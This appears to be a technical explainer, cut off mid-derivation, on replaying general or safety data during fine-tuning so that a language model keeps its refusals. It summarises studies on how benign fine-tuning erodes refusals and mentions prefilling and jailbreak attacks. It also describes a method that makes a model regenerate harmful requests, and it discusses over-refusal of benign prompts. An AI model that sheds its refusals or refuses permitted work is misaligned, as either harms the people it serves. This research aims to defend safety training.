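# Replaying earlier data during safety fine-tuning to preserve a language model's refusals

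## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals and what replay does

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a very large body of text and then on examples of how an assistant should behave, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers or companies usually train the assistant further. For example, a company may train it on the company's own records, or a developer may teach it another rule about what to refuse. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it can weaken refusals unrelated to the new data.

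Replay, an idea decades older than language models, is meant to keep new training from weakening earlier behaviour. The developer mixes examples of the earlier behaviour into the new training data, so that the model continues to train on it.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt x and a target response y. For each pair the training program computes the cross-entropy loss

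L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and yₜ for the t-th token of the response. The loss is small when the network gives every target token a high probability. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples, then repeats with the next batch.

Developers train models to refuse in the same way, by running supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Many then add a stage of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Papers in this area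 call a model "aligned" if it has gone through such training. An aligned model refuses by assigning high probability to certain tokens after certain prompts, and the weights that produce its refusals also produce its other outputs, such as recipes and Python code.

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a LoRA adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W₀ and added the product of two thin matrices:

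W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of r = 8 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The adapter then has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. Adapters on two such matrices in each of 32 layers have about 4.2 million trainable numbers in total.

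Freezing W₀ preserves the original weights, so deleting the adapter restores the original model. But the model can behave differently while the adapter is in use, because the network computes with the sum of W₀ and the adapter's update.

### Measuring refusals

Two rates recur in almost every experiment on this subject. The attack success rate (ASR) covers harmful prompts:

ASR = harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully ÷ all harmful test prompts

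The over-refusal rate covers benign ones, usually borderline prompts that merely resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer:

Over-refusal rate = benign test prompts that the model refuses ÷ all benign test prompts

Lower is better for both. Some authors reserve "attack success rate" for tests that involve an adversarial attack and call the plain ratio the harmfulness rate, but the arithmetic is the same. Neither number means much alone, as two imaginary models make plain:

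- Model A refuses every request: ASR 0%, over-refusal rate 100%.
- Model B answers every request: ASR 100%, over-refusal rate 0%.

Model A would win any ranking by ASR, and nobody could use it. A real case is odder still. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned Granite Guardian, a small model built to screen requests for other systems, on 2,000 ordinary instructions. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, yet its rate of harmful compliance was also 0%, because every output had become off-topic or incoherent. ASR would record that wreck as perfectly safe. If its answers to benign prompts were equally incoherent, the over-refusal rate would look perfect too, which is a good reason to report a score for ordinary usefulness beside the two rates. (The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so one answer moves the result by five points. The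 training used a rank-8 LoRA adapter, so a frozen W₀ was no protection.)

### Catastrophic forgetting, from arithmetic to language models

The underlying problem is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 that contain a two. A single pass through the second set ruined its performance on the first. Even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appear in both sets, suffered badly in the first passes. Changing the learning rate, adding hidden units and freezing some connections did not solve the problem.

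Their second experiment suggests the remedy. The network learned two lists of paired associates when trained on both together, but when trained on one after the other, it forgot almost all of the first list after an amount of training that leaves people remembering about half of it. So the network could hold both lists, and it forgot the first because they were presented in sequence.

Replay makes sequential training closer to joint training. Robins (1995) proposed rehearsal, which means retraining the network on some of the old items along with the new ones, and pseudo-rehearsal, which uses the network's own outputs when the old items are no longer available. Generative replay is a later form of pseudo-rehearsal. Rolnick and colleagues (2019) applied experience replay to continual learning with modern networks, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) and Scialom and colleagues (2022)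 applied replay to language models that learn a series of tasks.

That line of work aimed to preserve task performance, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that its methods were not designed to preserve alignment. McCloskey and Cohen could have put the ones addition problems back into the training set at any time, whereas someone who fine-tunes an open model seldom has the examples that taught it to refuse. A safety replay set for such a model therefore usually consists of substitutes, with prompts from public collections and refusals from the model itself or another source.

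### The first demonstration in aligned chat models

Later papers start from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

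| Model | New training data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ within a model because each data set came with its own system prompt. Deliberate attacks raised the rates far more, with ten explicitly harmful examples taking GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%. But the benign rows are the relevant ones for a developer with no bad intentions. Llama-2 lost more of its refusals with larger learning rates and smaller batches, but the loss did not keep growing with more epochs. In both models, refusals weakened most in malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

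In an early trial of safety replay in the same paper, Qi and colleagues mixed harmful prompts paired with refusals, taken from a set by Bianchi and colleagues, into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack success rate after training was 21.8% with 250 of these examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. All three rates are below the 31.8% measured without the added refusals, but well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model had acquired its refusals through RLHF, and that training it to imitate refusals may not restore what RLHF had produced. The limited recovery could also be because the added refusals were not the model's own, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations.

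### Why harmless data reach the refusals

Fine-tuning weakens refusals partly because the SFT loss includes only the new examples. Suppose a step that improves summaries of conversations also makes "I cannot" slightly less likely after a request for a bomb recipe. This change does not affect the loss, and the next step starts from the weaker refusal. Replay adds refusals back into the loss, so making them less likely raises that part of the loss.

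This accounts for refusals being free to drift. It does not account for how quickly they go. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered an explanation that has shaped most later work: safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. For a harmful answer h with first token h₁, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

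p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first few tokens, without changing the probability of the rest once those tokens are in place. That seems to be roughly what happens. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful benchmark. Along the text of harmful answers, its next-token probabilities differed from those of its unaligned base model far more in the first few positions than later. Forcing the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its attack success rate from 68.6% to 2.1%, and forcing the aligned model to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate to 42.1%.

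Fine-tuning on harmless data also strongly affects the first tokens of an answer. A chat model has learned to open ordinary answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a typical task data set start with the content. The model therefore assigns a low probability to the first token of those answers, which makes the loss and its gradient large there. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of conversation summaries, its ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten gradient steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. Training on a database-query task gave an ASR of 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

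The paper presents the link between large early gradients and lost refusals as a hypothesis, but one of its side experiments supports it rather well. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, with nothing else changed, left the final ASR on SAMSum at 3.8% instead of 23.4%, with no loss in task performance. If a replay experiment's comparison run omits this warmup, some of the benefit attributed to replay may therefore be benefit that warmup would also have provided. The loss of refusals also varies across models. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's ASR rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% on SAMSum, but its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, so the small increase may not be due to the model itself.

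*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives shallow alignment mathematically for SFT and DPO under stated assumptions. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the response about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The depth of alignment thus depends on how developers train the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not show that safety is merely a filter attached to the front of a model.

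Two papers make it unlikely that cleaning the new data would preserve refusals well enough to make replay unnecessary. The case for cleaning rests on a rival account, in which a few harmless-looking examples do the damage because their gradients oppose the safety-relevant directions in weight space. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that safety broke to a comparable degree whether the benign subset had the highest gradient scores, the lowest scores or no selection at all. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even updates that start out perpendicular to the safety-relevant directions later bend into them, because of the curvature of the new task's loss. Its central result is a theorem about gradient descent, so how much of the erosion in actual models it explains would have to be tested.

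### Training order and uneven loss

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model forgets safety training more easily than capability training. They paired each of three capability tasks (one of school science questions, two of commonsense questions) with each of three safety tasks: judging whether a statement about a social group is toxic, answering questions designed to expose social bias, and responding gracefully after someone objects to an unsafe remark. Each data set had 2,261 examples. For each of the nine pairs, they trained one copy of the model on capability then safety, and another in the reverse order. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task after training on the second.

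In all nine pairs of safety and capability tasks, the safety task lost more accuracy when trained first than the capability task did. The average drop was 17.9 percentage points for safety and 3.8 for capability. Accuracy on bias questions fell 43.5 points after training on science questions, while accuracy on science questions fell 1.0 point after training on bias questions. In the worst toxicity case, accuracy ended at 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

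An average can hide a larger loss in one group. After training on the science questions, accuracy on the toxicity task dropped by 6.9 points overall but by about 14 on statements about Muslims, which also had the largest drop after each of the other two capability tasks. This result and the uneven results across categories in the 2023 experiment suggest that a single ASR figure can be misleading, because it can barely change even when the model stops refusing one kind of request.

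For the difference between tasks, Ung and colleagues point to curvature. Near a minimum of the first task's loss, a change Δθ in the weights raises that loss by about

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and ρ(H) its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how steep the walls of the valley are. The same step therefore does more damage in a narrow valley. The toxicity and bias tasks ended in much sharper minima than the capability tasks did, and across the six tasks sharpness accounted for 85% of the variance in forgetting. The bound also agrees with their finding that a higher learning rate in the second stage, which makes for larger steps, increased the forgetting. Recovery was cheap: a third round of training on 5% of the original safety data, some 113 examples, nearly restored the lost accuracy. That is relearning after the fact, not replay during the new training,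 but it suggests that the old behaviour had not gone far.

These results apply only partly to refusals. The researchers chose the base version of Llama-2 7B because a chat model's refusals would have interfered with their measurements, and two of the three safety tasks are short-answer questions with fixed formats. The third, a free-form dialogue task, is the closest to a chat model's refusal, and its score fell the least, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. Later papers, such as *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), study longer chains of training.

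### Two situations that call for replay

The content of the new data matters a great deal. In situation (a), an aligned model learns an ordinary task, such as summarising conversations or solving arithmetic problems, and should keep refusing what it refused before. In situation (b), an aligned model learns a new, narrow safety policy and must keep the old one. For example, a developer might take a general assistant that already refuses to help with weapons and fraud, and train it to refuse to give personalised drug dosages while still answering general questions about medicines.

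The new data in (a) contain no refusals, so the main worry is a rising attack success rate (ASR). The new data in (b) contain many refusals, and training on them directly affects the opening tokens that the old policy also relies on. The model might start to refuse too much, including every question that mentions a drug, or learn the new boundary at the expense of older ones. A replay set that works for (a) may therefore not suit (b), where borderline benign prompts probably matter as much as harmful ones.

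Most published tests are of (a), including the 2023 experiment with Alpaca and Dolly, the work on guard models, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which compares continual-learning methods while models learn grade-school mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Ung and colleagues' safety-then-capability order is similar, except that the starting model is not aligned.

The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues comes closer to (b). To teach Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover after starting a harmful answer, they trained it on 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals, half of the time placing the refusal after up to 100 tokens of harmful text. Each batch combined 16 of these examples with 64 ordinary Alpaca instructions answered by the original model, so the method used both general and generative replay. The ASR with five harmful tokens prefilled fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, while the model's win rate on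 AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness against an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the replayed examples were meant to protect helpfulness, and the training extended the existing refusal policy without adding a rule that might compete with it. A general win rate can also miss over-refusal, since a model could start refusing borderline benign prompts with little effect on its score.

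## Replaying general instructions and pretraining text

The Alpaca instructions in that last experiment had nothing to do with safety. Replaying general data like this is convenient because ordinary prompts and web text are plentiful and nobody has to handle harmful material. If it also protected refusals, a developer could do without a safety replay set. There is good evidence that general replay protects general ability, but hardly any studies have measured its effect on refusals, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to rely on it to protect them.

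General replay came into the training of chat models as a way to preserve general ability while a model learned alignment. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early assistant trained with RLHF, had a variant named PPO-ptx, which mixed next-word prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, cite it as an early attempt to reduce the "alignment tax", the general ability that a model can lose during alignment training. A developer who fine-tunes an already aligned model wants to preserve its alignment as well as its general ability.

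### Replaying the model's own answers

The developer takes prompts from a public collection of instructions and pairs them with answers from the same collection or with answers the model wrote before fine-tuning. The developer then mixes these pairs into the new data and trains the model on the combined set.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested these choices on a version of situation (a), in which an aligned model learns an ordinary task. They taught three small chat models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) new facts using 9,600 question-answer pairs from either energy and engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. Without replay, scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. SmolLM3's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 71% to 9% after the biomedical training. Scores barely changed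 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the researchers scored from the probabilities of the answer options.

The models had become terse. The new answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When one prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the fine-tuned SmolLM3 wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

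For replay, Shi and colleagues took 9,600 general prompts, split equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Each model answered them once before training. Every training step then combined 32 new examples with 32 replayed ones and lowered the loss

L = L_new + λ · E_h[ D_KL( p₀(· | h) ‖ p_θ(· | h) ) ]

Here h is a replayed prompt followed by the saved answer up to some token, p₀(· | h) is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, and p_θ(· | h) is that of the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The weight λ was 0.25.

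This replay reduced the average decline on five general benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts as well as they did without it. Shi and colleagues also varied what they replayed. The figures below are averages over the three models and two domains.

| Text on which the model repeats old behaviour | Author of the answers | Training signal | Change on IFEval | Average decline |
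|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new task's questions and answers | Dataset | KL | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Free text generated without any prompt | Model | KL | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| General instructions | Dataset | Cross-entropy | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| General instructions | Model | Cross-entropy | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | Model | KL | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same prompts and the same loss, and the model's own answers more than halve the decline. Shi and colleagues explain this by style. The dataset's answers are written differently from the model's, so fitting them moves the model away from its original behaviour in yet another direction. On SmolLM3, the dataset's answers lowered MMLU by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other. Length alone does not account for the difference, since on a mathematics benchmark the dataset's answers kept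 responses at their old length and still cost 4.3 points, against 0.2 with the model's own answers and the KL loss. (The same idea carries over to safety data, as in *GR-SAP* (2026), where the model writes its own safety examples.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that about ten thousand general instructions, which the model answers once, provide a safeguard with little compute. No biomedical run took more than 2.22 GPU-hours, even though the replayed answers contained about ten times as many tokens as the new data. However, all three models were small, and training lasted only 300 steps. The researchers also say they did not test whether the protection extends to abilities absent from the replay data, and they give safety behaviour as their first example.

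### Why ordinary prompts may leave refusals exposed

The mathematics in the same paper gives a reason to take that caveat seriously. For a small change δ in the weights, the replay term is approximately

L_R(θ₀ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ H_R δ, with H_R = E_h[ J_hᵀ K_h J_h ]

The matrix J_h describes how the model's output scores at h respond to each weight, and K_h depends on the original probabilities at h. If δ leaves the outputs unchanged on every replayed prompt, then J_h δ = 0 and the penalty is zero, even if δ changes the model's answer to a request for a bomb recipe.

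Suppose one weight shifts the opening words of all answers and another shifts them only after harmful prompts. General replay holds the first weight in place but does not constrain the second. It therefore protects refusals only to the extent that the damage comes from changes to weights of the first kind.

Replaying general instructions might help preserve refusals quite a lot. Qi and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals largely by changing the first few tokens of answers. A chat model's own earlier answers to general prompts have the openings it used before fine-tuning, so replaying them could help preserve those openings on all prompts, including the ones it should refuse. But the model might learn to keep its old openings only on the kinds of prompts in the replay set, with no effect on harmful ones.

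Replaying a dataset's original answers looks riskier than replaying answers the model wrote. A developer would draw general replay data from collections like Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuning on them sharply raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's ASR in the 2023 experiment. Replaying such a collection with its original answers could therefore weaken refusals further. Having the model write the replayed answers may matter even more for refusals than for general ability, though no one seems to have tested this.

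### Web text in place of the original training data

The original pretraining data are seldom available, so researchers usually replay similar text instead. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). They trained LoRA adapters on four Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter learned one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a passage or writing a headline, from 1,000 examples. They combined the web text with a KL penalty that kept the adapted model's outputs on the new task close to the original model's.

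| Training | Average loss on six general benchmarks (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With a weak KL penalty (0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| With one web passage per new example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With both | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| With web text and a stronger penalty (0.01) | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The adapters were less than 0.5% of the size of the models, yet without replay the losses were large and grew with model size, from 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.9 at 14 billion. Replay and the weak penalty together removed most of the loss without hurting performance on the new task. The stronger penalty removed all of it but kept the model from learning part of the new task.

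These results are hard to reconcile with those of Shi and colleagues. In their experiments, a KL penalty on the new task's own answers barely helped, whereas Riemer and colleagues' stronger penalty, applied to the new task without replay, held the loss to 1.2 points. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Shi and colleagues updated every weight on 9,600 examples, while Riemer and colleagues trained small adapters on 1,000 and used a different form of the penalty. The choice of replayed text may therefore matter less in some training set-ups than in others.

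The two groups also disagree about self-generated data. Riemer and colleagues replayed examples written by the model and found them too alike to make a meaningful difference. The variety in Shi and colleagues' data probably came from the 9,600 varied prompts they supplied. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying the model's own text eliminated forgetting of the pretraining distribution. Shi and colleagues used that paper's method of sampling without a prompt for the third row of their table, where it preserved a chat model's behaviour less well.

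Riemer and colleagues' six benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense, code, instruction following and truthfulness. None of them tests refusals.

A developer might still worry that replay takes training effort away from the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can do the reverse. They trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and then on 4 million tokens from one target domain, and varied the share of web text in the second stage while holding the total number of steps fixed. To express the benefit, they asked how many times as much target data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss on unseen text from that domain:

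- 1.87 times for Flan, a collection of instructions
- 1.49 times for FineMath, a collection of mathematical text
- 1.09 times for StarCoder, a collection of program code

(The 1.87 is for FineMath according to a figure caption in the paper, but for Flan according to the results section.) With a better learning-rate schedule that ran through both stages, replay still brought gains of 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53 times. At a more realistic model size, replaying general instructions while teaching Llama 3.1 8B to navigate websites improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%, and replaying web text while teaching it Basque improved its accuracy on a question-answering test by 2%.

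The benefit of replay depended on how rare the target domain was in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the StarCoder data into the first stage, replay stopped helping. A narrow refusal policy might count as a rare target, in which case general replay would help a model learn it. But they didn't test such a policy, and in experiments with safety data, general replay has tended to have the opposite effect.

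### A large model with a safety test

One replay project did include a safety benchmark. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a LoRA adaptation of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters. The aim was to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and better use of a computer terminal. NVIDIA had published its training data, so Drayson could replay some of the originals. The mixture had three replay components:

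- 8,200 chat and instruction examples, with answers from the original model
- 2,060 of the original model's long reasoning traces
- 15,000 instruction-following conversations from NVIDIA's own post-training data

Together they made up about 22% of roughly 116,000 examples. None was chosen for safety, although a large set of ordinary conversations may well contain a few refusals.

Drayson tested the original and adapted models on AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for models that can use tools. The share of harmful tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on, so safety did not get worse on this test. But Drayson did not run a safety test on a version trained without replay, so the results don't show that replay was the reason. The difference with reasoning on is only about two tasks, and it may be due to chance because the models' answers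 were randomly sampled. The original model also completed most of the harmful tasks with reasoning off, so it had few refusals to lose.

The smaller trials behind the design are also inconclusive. On a 4-billion-parameter relative of the model, instruction-following accuracy fell from 88.7% to 86.1% after training without synthetic replay, but only to 88.2% with it. Mathematics accuracy fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without synthetic replay and to 81.1% with it. Drayson changed other settings between these runs and warns against treating them as controlled comparisons.

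### When the new data are safety data

Sun and colleagues tested situation (b), in which an aligned model learns a further safety policy. They trained two chat models on 10,000 examples from a safety data set, then repeated the training with 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback mixed in. StrongREJECT is a benchmark of harmful requests, and a higher score here means a safer model. IFEval is again the measure of general ability.

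| Model and method | Test | Original model | Safety data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | StrongREJECT | 56.6 | 97.3 | 71.4 |
| | IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | StrongREJECT | 56.6 | 97.7 | 57.3 |
| | IFEval | 67.3 | 41.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 |
| | IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 63.6 | 46.9 |
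| | IFEval | 64.3 | 63.2 | 62.9 |

General data reduced the safety gain in every case. On Llama with DPO, it restored most of the lost instruction following but removed almost all of the safety gain, so the model answered harmful requests about as readily as it had before safety fine-tuning. With SFT, general data did little for instruction following, and on Qwen it made instruction following worse. UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, so this may be the same problem that Shi and colleagues had with dataset answers.

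The proportion of general text probably matters as well. In one run by Sun and colleagues, adding the general data raised the input from 3.97 million to 25.21 million tokens. General text made up half of the examples but about 84% of the tokens, so a loss averaged over tokens would give it most of the weight.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found the same dilution when they updated all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past refusals) paired with safe responses, which cut the ASR on a separate jailbreak test, WildJailbreak, from 18.3% to 0.05%. When they added 12,000 general instructions to the training data, the ASR fell only to 15.3%.

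The near-perfect figure is somewhat suspect because the model trained on safety data alone also dropped from 54.5% to 9.3% on MMLU. When Mou and colleagues read its outputs, they found that models trained this way often refused benign instructions, so some of the safety that general data "diluted" was indiscriminate refusal. With the general data, MMLU rose to 63.4%, above its starting point. In situation (b), general replay can be useful for keeping a model answering ordinary questions, even if it does nothing for the earlier refusals.

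Adding borderline benign prompts addresses that problem more directly. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a mix with one such prompt for every harmful prompt. In an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the ASR on WildJailbreak rose by 3.0 to 4.8 points. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding just 100 benign examples to the safety training greatly reduced over-refusal and left the ASR between 4.0% and 7.3%. Both results describe which prompts a model refuses after new safety training, and neither shows whether refusals learned earlier survive it.

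### Refusal training without general data

Mou and colleagues also report a result that seems to make general replay unnecessary. They trained LoRA adapters on the same 4,000 jailbreak prompts and safe responses, with no general data. Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while its scores changed little on MMLU (54.5% to 53.5%), mathematics (45.8% to 45.6%) and code (68.6% to 68.4%). Qwen2.5 7B did nearly as well. Mistral 7B lost more, with MMLU down about 3.5 points.

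Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions to which the matrix responds, and S holds the strength of each response. V₀ denotes the strongest directions of the original matrix, and V_Δ those of the update. If V_ΔᵀV₀ is close to zero, the update responds mostly to inputs to which the original matrix responds only weakly, so it should do little to disturb the old computations. Mou and colleagues found that the largest entries of this product were usually below 0.1 for the adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, even though the adapters' updates were larger in most layers.

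LoRA does not always preserve general ability. Riemer and colleagues' adapters caused large losses, and Mou and colleagues' finance and code adapters hurt general ability more than their safety adapter did. Refusal training may do less damage than other kinds of fine-tuning, but when Sun and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on safety data alone, IFEval scores fell from 67.3 to 51.2 on Llama and from 64.3 to 51.4 on Qwen, further than with full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues' main comparison does not include IFEval. Whether a safety adapter preserves general ability seems to depend on the safety data and on which abilities the researchers test.

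The result shows even less about preserving earlier safety behaviour, since a model's general ability, such as its score in mathematics, does not show whether it still refuses to help with fraud. The nearest evidence is a second experiment, in which Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added them in three successive rounds. Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.75% and finally 1.5%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figures are overall rates and do not show how the model handled the first group of attacks after the third round. All three rounds also trained the model towards the same behaviour, refusing harmful requests. A narrow policy of refusing some drug questions and answering others could conflict with an earlier policy in a way that these rounds could not.

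The orthogonality argument has a similar gap. It relies on comparing the update with the strongest directions of each original matrix, but the directions that matter for refusals may not be among them.

### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment that compares general replay with safety replay on refusal benchmarks, either for an ordinary new task or for a new safety policy. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* comes close for situation (a). Its training runs combine 500 safety examples with 5,000 examples of each new task, and it compares several losses on the safety examples with training on the task alone. Replacing the safety examples with 500 general instructions, answered by the original model, would add the missing comparison.

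The result would also help distinguish between the two ways refusals might erode. If the damage comes mainly from a shift in how the model opens every answer, general replay should recover much of the lost safety. If it comes from changes specific to harmful prompts, general replay would restore scores on general benchmarks but the ASR would stay high, and only safety replay would lower it. A fair test would use the same number of replayed tokens for both kinds of replay, because general answers are often much longer than refusals, and would also report over-refusal.

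Testing situation (b) would require separate attack success rates for the old and new policies. Sun and colleagues' scores can't be used instead, because their safety data taught the models to refuse harmful requests in general, and these new refusals could have masked the loss of old ones.

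## Choosing the safety examples to replay

A developer who decides on safety replay needs harmful prompts with refusals, and preferably some borderline benign prompts with helpful answers. There are three places to get them:

- the original alignment data, which taught the model to refuse in the first place
- public safety datasets, which other researchers have collected
- the model itself, which can write new prompts and answer them

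The original safety data would be the natural choice but are seldom available. Public datasets are large and free, but in some experiments replaying them left a model less safe than no replay. Examples the model generates itself keep its style, which made a large difference to general replay in experiments by Shi and colleagues, but they also repeat its mistakes. Nearly all the experiments that compare these sources cover situation (a), fine-tuning on an ordinary new task.

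### How a model can write its own replay set

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen built a safety replay set from little more than the model and a list of 38 kinds of harm, including terrorism, cybercrime, copyright issues and environmental damage.

To get a harmful prompt, they claim in a message to the model that it once refused a request on one of these topics, and ask it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. They also write the start of the model's reply, up to an opening quotation mark, so the model continues with a request that it might refuse. They sample 512 continuations for each topic, about 19,500 in all, and send every request back to the model as a new message to collect its answer.

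Three filters then remove poor requests:

- **Perplexity.** A small language model measures how predictable each request is. The most predictable 5% tend to be trivial and the least predictable 5% tend to be noise, so both groups go.
- **Duplicates.** An embedding model turns each request into a vector. If two vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85, only one request stays.
- **Relevance.** A request goes if its similarity to the topic keyword is below 0.5.

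Fang and colleagues check the answers with WildGuard, an open model that classifies prompts and responses for safety. If an answer is unsafe, they send the request again with a note that it is harmful and that the model should refuse it. They then put the request in the replay set with the new answer.

A request is "difficult" if the model's first answer was unsafe and "easy" if it was safe. Difficult requests usually make up less than 10% of the data, so a random sample would contain few of them. The replay set therefore has equal numbers of each, provided there are enough difficult ones. The whole procedure takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the developer can reuse the result for other tasks.

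### Query shift and alignment residual

Fang and colleagues argue that the generated data can stand in for the original alignment data. They write the original data as

C_s(x, y) = D_s(x) μ_s(y | x)

where D_s is the distribution of prompts and μ_s the distribution of answers to each prompt. The generated data are Ĉ(x, y) = D̂(x) P_θ(y | x), with prompts from D̂ and answers from the model. The KL divergence between the two then splits into two parts:

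D_KL(C_s ‖ Ĉ) = D_KL(D_s ‖ D̂) + E_{x∼D_s}[ D_KL(μ_s(· | x) ‖ P_θ(· | x)) ]

The query shift, D_KL(D_s ‖ D̂), measures how much the generated prompts differ from the original ones. The remaining part, the alignment residual, measures how much the model's answers differ from the original answers, averaged over the original prompts.

For example, suppose half of the original prompts are about weapons and half about fraud. If the generated prompts have the same split, and resemble the originals within each topic, the query shift is zero. If 90% of them are about weapons and 10% about fraud, it is

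½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

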